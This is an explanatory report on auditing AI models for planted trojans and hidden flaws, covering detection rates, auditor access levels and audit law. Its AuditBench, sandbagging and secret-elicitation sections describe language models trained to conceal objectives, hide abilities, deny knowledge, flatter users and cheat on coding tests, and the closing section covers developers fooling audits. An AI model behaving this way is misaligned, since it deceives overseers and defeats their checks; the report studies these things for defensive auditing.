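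Reese and colleagues also conclude that large language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. This may be too pessimistic about triggers that are fixed strings, because scanners published in 2026 have since recovered many planted strings from small and medium-sized language models. The conclusion does fit the poor results for triggers defined by their meaning.

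### How far the results apply to accidental flaws

Casper and colleagues warn that trojans may be much easier to find than ordinary bugs because the planted links are unusually strong. This warning applies best to the patch and style triggers, most of which worked more than 90% of the time. The natural-object triggers worked 18% to 43% of the time, which is closer to the effect of faces on the mortarboard photographs, so their results are probably the better guide to accidental flaws of that strength.

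Even those triggers are easier to notice than accidental flaws, because the researchers chose the targets at random and the resulting links are absurd. A chair in a picture of a salmon immediately looks wrong. Water looks normal in a picture of a waterbird, so an examiner could see it clearly and never suspect that the model would label an empty lake "waterbird".

Multiple choice also makes the task easier. Someone who sees a blurry orange shape with a green top might choose "carrot" from a list of eight objects, but without the list they might take it for a flower, a piece of fruit or a meaningless pattern. Specialists can sometimes guess the secret triggers without a list, but this has been shown only for four objects in one network.

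Trials with accidental flaws have no complete list of flaws to check the results against. Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on an ordinary ResNet18, pairing each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with. The search selected ten natural pictures for each pair, or 50,000 in all. Of these, 6.9% caused the intended error on at least half of the photographs they were pasted into. The rate was 10.4% for pictures cut from photographs of the target class, so SNAFUE's pictures came fairly close while showing the target class less directly.

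Some results suggest real shortcuts. Pasting in a picture of a cat could make the network label an envelope "carton", and pasting in a picture of young children could make it label a tandem bicycle "tricycle". But nobody knows how many such weaknesses the network has, so 6.9% is not a detection rate. When the researchers tried to turn clothing into traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 pictures worked on at least half of the photographs. SNAFUE may have missed weaknesses, or there may have been few to find.

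Human labels can provide a partial check on a method's findings, but they cover few classes. The 15 spurious classes on which Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER were the only ones of their kind in Salient ImageNet. *LINE* (2026), which also describes a network's features in words, follows the same approach with only three spurious classes and three core ones. These labels cover only features that people noticed in real images, so they can't show whether a method misses a flaw nobody has noticed.

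### An audit of 1,000 classes

Suppose that an auditor examines a classifier with 1,000 classes, 50 of which have a serious flaw. The method reveals half of the flaws and raises a false alarm for 10% of the sound classes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 flawed classes | 25 | 25 |
| 950 sound classes | 95 | 855 |

The auditor gets 25 true leads and 95 false ones, so only 21% of the leads are right. Of the classes the method doesn't flag, 2.8% have a flaw, compared with 5% of all classes.

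The 50% detection rate is close to the best result in the 2023 survey, and may be too high for accidental flaws. The 10% false-alarm rate is an assumption. The survey could not measure one, because every question was about a class with a trojan and one of the eight options was always right. A better benchmark would include clean classes and let participants answer that nothing is wrong. The share of leads that are right depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which would have to fall to about 2.6% for half of them to be right.

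Using more methods helps less than the survey suggests. If the auditor adds a second method with the same rates and independent errors, and follows up every class that either one flags, the expected number of true leads rises from 25 to 37.5, but false leads rise from 95 to 180.5. Following up only the classes that both flag gives an expected 12.5 true leads and 9.5 false ones.

The auditor can instead check each lead on real photographs. At 60 photographs per lead, the original 120 leads would take 7,200 photographs. If this check confirms 90% of the leads that point to real flaws and 5% of the false ones, about 27 leads remain, and 83% of them are right. A developer could manage a list of that length, but it includes none of the 25 flaws that the method failed to flag.

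## Which methods an outside auditor can run

Many outside auditors can only send an image classifier pictures and read its outputs. Most of the methods that revealed planted trojans in such models need more access than that, so these auditors can't run them, however well the methods perform in tests.

### Levels of access

An auditor may have any of these:

- Labels only: the auditor sends an input and learns the predicted class, or reads a language model's reply.
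- Scores: the auditor also gets the logit or probability of each class, or of each possible next token.
- Gradients: the auditor can compute how a score would change if any part of the input changed slightly.
- Weights: the auditor holds the model's parameters, and so can compute gradients and internal activations or retrain the model.
- Training data: the auditor can examine what the model learned from. A developer can grant or refuse this separately from the rest.

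*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability only to query a model, white-box access as full access to its internals, and grey-box access as anything in between. It also defines "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

This table gives the least access that each method needs. An auditor who holds the weights can run all of them.

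| Method | Least access to the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Copy/paste check, spurious score | Labels | Photographs and a suspected feature |
| ProbeLLM | Replies | A language model to write and judge questions |
| Designed experiments | Scores | An image generator and a list of factors |
| UNBOX, SAIA | Scores | An image generator |
| Investigator models | Probabilities of chosen replies | Ordinary prompts |
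| Feature visualization and prototypes of a class | Gradients | None for the basic versions |
| DiffExplainer, DEXTER | Gradients | An image generator |
| Neural Cleanse, adversarial patches | Gradients | Ordinary photographs |
| ARCA, fluent dreaming | Gradients | A behaviour or unit to target |
| SNAFUE | Gradients and activations | Photographs and a library of natural patches |
| TextCAVs | Activations and last-layer weights | Images and a model like CLIP |
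| DeepInversion | Weights, including stored statistics | None |
| FreeEagle, HTell, DFBScanner | Weights | Other networks, to set thresholds |
| Search for glitch tokens | Weights | None |
| Microsoft's trigger scanner | Weights | Ordinary prompts |
| Training-data reconstruction | Weights | The range of pixel values |

Only the methods in the first five rows work with queries alone. Many of the methods are labeled "data-free" because none strictly requires the training data, but the rest need more access to the model than queries provide. Carnemolla and colleagues write that DEXTER requires only the trained model, but it uses the model's gradients, which someone testing a commercial classifier over the internet cannot get. The earlier generator search in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) also needs gradients from the examined network.

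### The cost of estimating gradients from queries

An auditor who can see scores can estimate a gradient without computing it. The simplest way, called finite differences, is to change one input value by a small amount h, see how much the score changes, and divide by h:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x with xᵢ raised by h) − f(x)] / h

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so estimating one gradient by changing each value in turn takes 150,529 queries, including one for the original image. Each of Tagade and Rumbelow's prototypes took 512 steps, which would require about 77 million queries. At 100 queries a second, making one prototype would take almost nine days.

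Searching through a generator takes far fewer queries. If the generator turns a list of 128 numbers into a picture, each gradient takes 129 queries. A search of 512 steps then takes about 66,000 queries, or 11 minutes at about 100 queries per second.

Rounding can also make the pixel version fail. Suppose a logit changes by 0.01 for each unit of change in a pixel value. Raising that value by 0.01 changes the logit by 0.0001, and a service that rounds its scores to three decimal places would often show no change. If the service returns only labels, almost every single-pixel change would leave the label the same. A change to one of the generator's inputs usually alters the whole picture, so its effect on the score is easier to measure.

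Better estimators change all the inputs at once. Natural evolution strategies, for example, draw a random direction u, query the model a short distance σ along it and the same distance the other way, and repeat this for n directions:

gradient ≈ (1/n) Σ uᵢ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] / (2σ)

If the function is close to a weighted sum of d inputs, the cosine similarity between this estimate and the true gradient is roughly √[n/(n + d + 1)] with n directions. Ten directions take 20 queries and give a similarity of about 0.27 with 128 inputs, but only 0.008 with 150,528 pixel values. Although 0.27 is low, many small steps in roughly the right direction can still raise the score. Reaching the same similarity with pixels would take about 23,000 queries per step.

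Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, avoid gradients altogether. They designed their method, XDream, for neurons in the brains of monkeys, where nobody can compute a gradient, and tested it on artificial networks. It works as follows:

1. Start with 20 random lists of numbers, and have a generator turn each into a picture.
2. Show the pictures to the model and record how strongly the chosen unit responds to each.
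3. Choose pairs of lists as parents, favouring those whose pictures caused strong responses.
4. Make each new list by taking half its numbers from each parent, then randomly changing half of the result.
5. Return to step 2 with the new lists, and stop after 500 rounds, or 10,000 queries.

For one class in an older ImageNet classifier, XDream's final picture reached an activation of 72.4, compared with 40.6 for the best of all 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs. XDream beat the best photograph for the great majority of units tested, across several network designs and a network trained on photographs of places. Natural evolution strategies did about as well or slightly better, except when Xiao and Kreiman added noise to the responses. Searching over pixels instead of a generator's inputs worked poorly for most layers.

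These results show that activation maximization is practical with scores alone. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 10 million queries, or about 28 hours at 100 a second. However, the study measured only how strongly the units responded, and did not test whether the method could find a planted flaw. The picture for "loudspeaker" had some features like those of loudspeakers but didn't show a realistic one. An auditor would find such pictures as hard to interpret as those made with gradients.

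An auditor can also synthesize inputs on an open model and try them on the closed one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this approach. Each attempt takes one query to the closed model, but the method will tend to find weaknesses that the two models share. If only the closed model learned to rely on a hospital's metal token, searching the open model would give the auditor no reason to test for it.

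### What extra access achieved in tests

The most direct comparisons of access levels come from work on language models. In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective based on reward hacking (exploiting errors in how training measures success) and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench*. The exercise introduced user persona sampling, in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message. A model that has learned to conceal an objective in its own answers may reveal it when writing as the user. Four teams, only one of which failed, are too few to measure how much any kind of access contributed.

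*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder exercise. The auditors could not reliably distinguish models that hid their abilities from harmless ones, even when the auditors could retrain the models.

*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the test many times. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had one additional tool in each set-up. It then made ten guesses after investigating, and a run succeeded if any was right.

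| Additional tool | Access | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Queries | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | Queries | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the reply, with prompts from a helper model | Queries | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Queries | 30.9% |
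| Pushing activations towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the helper model. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it succeeded in about 35% of runs, no better than with chat alone. It often didn't use the tools, and in two thirds of the runs that allowed continuing raw text, it never tried it.

Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped only with some models. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these, five such tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger kind of training, the tools lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

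An auditing agent can find evidence about a behaviour and still fail to identify it. Some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of runs in which the agent found a bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. Supplying the start of the model's reply, with help from another model, raised it to 15 in 16.

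In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) also found that query techniques worked best. They trained models to know a secret, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it. Starting the model's reply with a phrase like "My secret is" was the most effective technique in every setting. Reading the activations also helped consistently, but less. The test was easier than a real audit because the auditor, a smaller language model, knew what kind of secret to look for.

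These results weaken the case for white-box access less than they might seem to. None of the activation tools used gradients to synthesize an input, so the tests do not show whether a search like ARCA would have helped. The successful query techniques also synthesized prompts, by having one model write them for another. Many services do not let users give the model raw text to continue or write part of its reply, so an auditor with an ordinary chat account could not have used the three best tools. Because every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent had ten guesses, the success rates do not show how many false leads an auditor would have to follow up.

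For image classifiers, the evidence suggests the opposite. In the 2024 competition, all five entries that named secret triggers used gradients or internal activations. UNBOX used only output probabilities to find that classifiers trained on the Waterbirds dataset rely on water backgrounds, but nobody has run it on the competition's trojans.

### The dispute over query access

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model has far too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and is unlikely to guess a hidden trigger. Queries also test the whole system at once. If a chatbot refuses a request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it, and the difference matters if someone later removes the filter.

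The strongest argument for access to a model's activations is that they can provide better evidence that a flaw is absent. If an auditor tests whether a language model changes its answers to suit the user's politics, the next conversation could always reveal a bias, however many the auditor has tried. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the model would have no basis for treating the two differently. Failure to train such a classifier, though, may only mean that the auditor chose the wrong kind.

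*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least query access, because queries show how the system behaves, work for any kind of model, and carry fewer risks than stronger access. This is compatible with the case for stronger access. Gradients and activations mainly help an auditor decide what to test, and the auditor still needs queries to confirm a flaw, whatever method suggested it.

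Developers may refuse more access to protect trade secrets and personal information, or because they worry that leaked weights would let others misuse the model. Casper and colleagues add that developers may want to avoid a thorough audit because it could reveal poor performance or careless risk management and expose the company to lawsuits. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input and output testing.

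An auditor can run more tests without receiving the weights by writing a program that the developer runs on its own computers, returning only the results. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access. It would suit feature visualization, since the developer could run all 512 steps and return only the finished picture. Returning every gradient would be riskier. For the simple classifier f = 2·water + 1·bird, the gradient is (2, 1), so a single gradient reveals all the weights. Deep networks are much harder to copy, but some combinations of internal values might still allow it. The auditor and developer would also need a way to settle disputes over individual requests.

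Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock version of the model and data, then submit them to run on the real ones. Or they could work at the developer's offices, on computers that don't let them copy anything. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which are routine in financial auditing, would reduce the remaining risk.

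Such arrangements were still uncommon in late 2025, when Cywiński and colleagues wrote that outside auditors generally had only black-box access to models before release.

### What the law gives auditors

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires them every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. To protect its secrets, the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The audit clause does not mention model weights or training data.

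Whether an auditor could demand them depends on what the audit needs. The audit checks compliance with the act, which mainly requires a developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on its risk assessments. An auditor might argue that checking those assessments requires rerunning some of them on the model, while a developer might reply that its records are enough. The act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits in early 2024, so the phrase may not resolve that disagreement.

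The audit report must at least describe the methods used and the kind of information reviewed. This helps because a reader who doesn't know what the auditor could examine learns little from a finding of "no problems". The public version may contain redactions. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that a developer that fails to arrange the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

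New York and California require disclosure instead. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and summarize how far they were involved. These duties do not require an audit or give outsiders a right to examine weights or data. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill originally required third-party audits but the final version did not.

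California's SB 53 doesn't require audits either. It requires published safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A California State Assembly analysis called it a "very light-touch approach". The law, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, also refers to an existing duty to publish documentation about the data used to train generative AI systems. An auditor might learn from such documentation that a model was trained on chest X-rays, but probably not that one hospital's scans all show a metal token.

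Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the European Union's AI Act with the New York and California laws, because they too generally require developers to assess and disclose risks. Disclosure of this kind doesn't give an independent auditor a model to test. (Regulators' own powers of inspection are a separate matter.)

The three state laws also cover only frontier models, which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A hospital that buys a pneumonia detector gets no access under any of them. The hospital would have to ask in the purchase contract for the weights, or at least for a service that returns gradients.

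### When the developer may be hiding something

Access to the weights is less useful if the developer has altered the network to make its feature visualizations misleading, which can be done while barely changing its accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations are not a reliable tool for audits by a third party, such as a regulator. They say that such deception may rarely be plausible and that they don't know whether it will become a realistic threat.

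The conclusion is too strong when the developer cooperates. If a hospital and its supplier both want to find the network's shortcuts, neither has a reason to deceive the other, and the pictures are as useful to the hospital as to the supplier's own staff. They may still mislead by accident, since an input that maximizes the network's response guarantees little about how the network treats other inputs. However, the hospital can test each suspected shortcut on new radiographs.

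If the developer is uncooperative, the auditor should give no weight to pictures that look harmless. In an earlier example, 30% of models had a flaw, and a method that revealed the flaw in half of those models found nothing in the model being audited. That result lowered the probability that the model was flawed from 30% to 18%. If half of the developers with flawed models had altered them to defeat the method, it would reveal only a quarter of the flaws, and the probability would fall only to 24%. If all of those developers had done so, the probability would stay at 30%.

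A synthesized picture is still useful if it leads the auditor to a flaw, because once the auditor has confirmed the flaw on real inputs, the developer cannot dismiss it by saying the picture was unreliable.

Switching to other evidence only partly solves the problem. Geirhos and colleagues point out that developers can also manipulate which real photographs appear to activate a unit most. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows which queries an auditor will send can correct those answers and leave the underlying flaw in place. An auditor who suspects this should keep the test images secret, include some that look like ordinary use, and send them to the version of the model that customers use.
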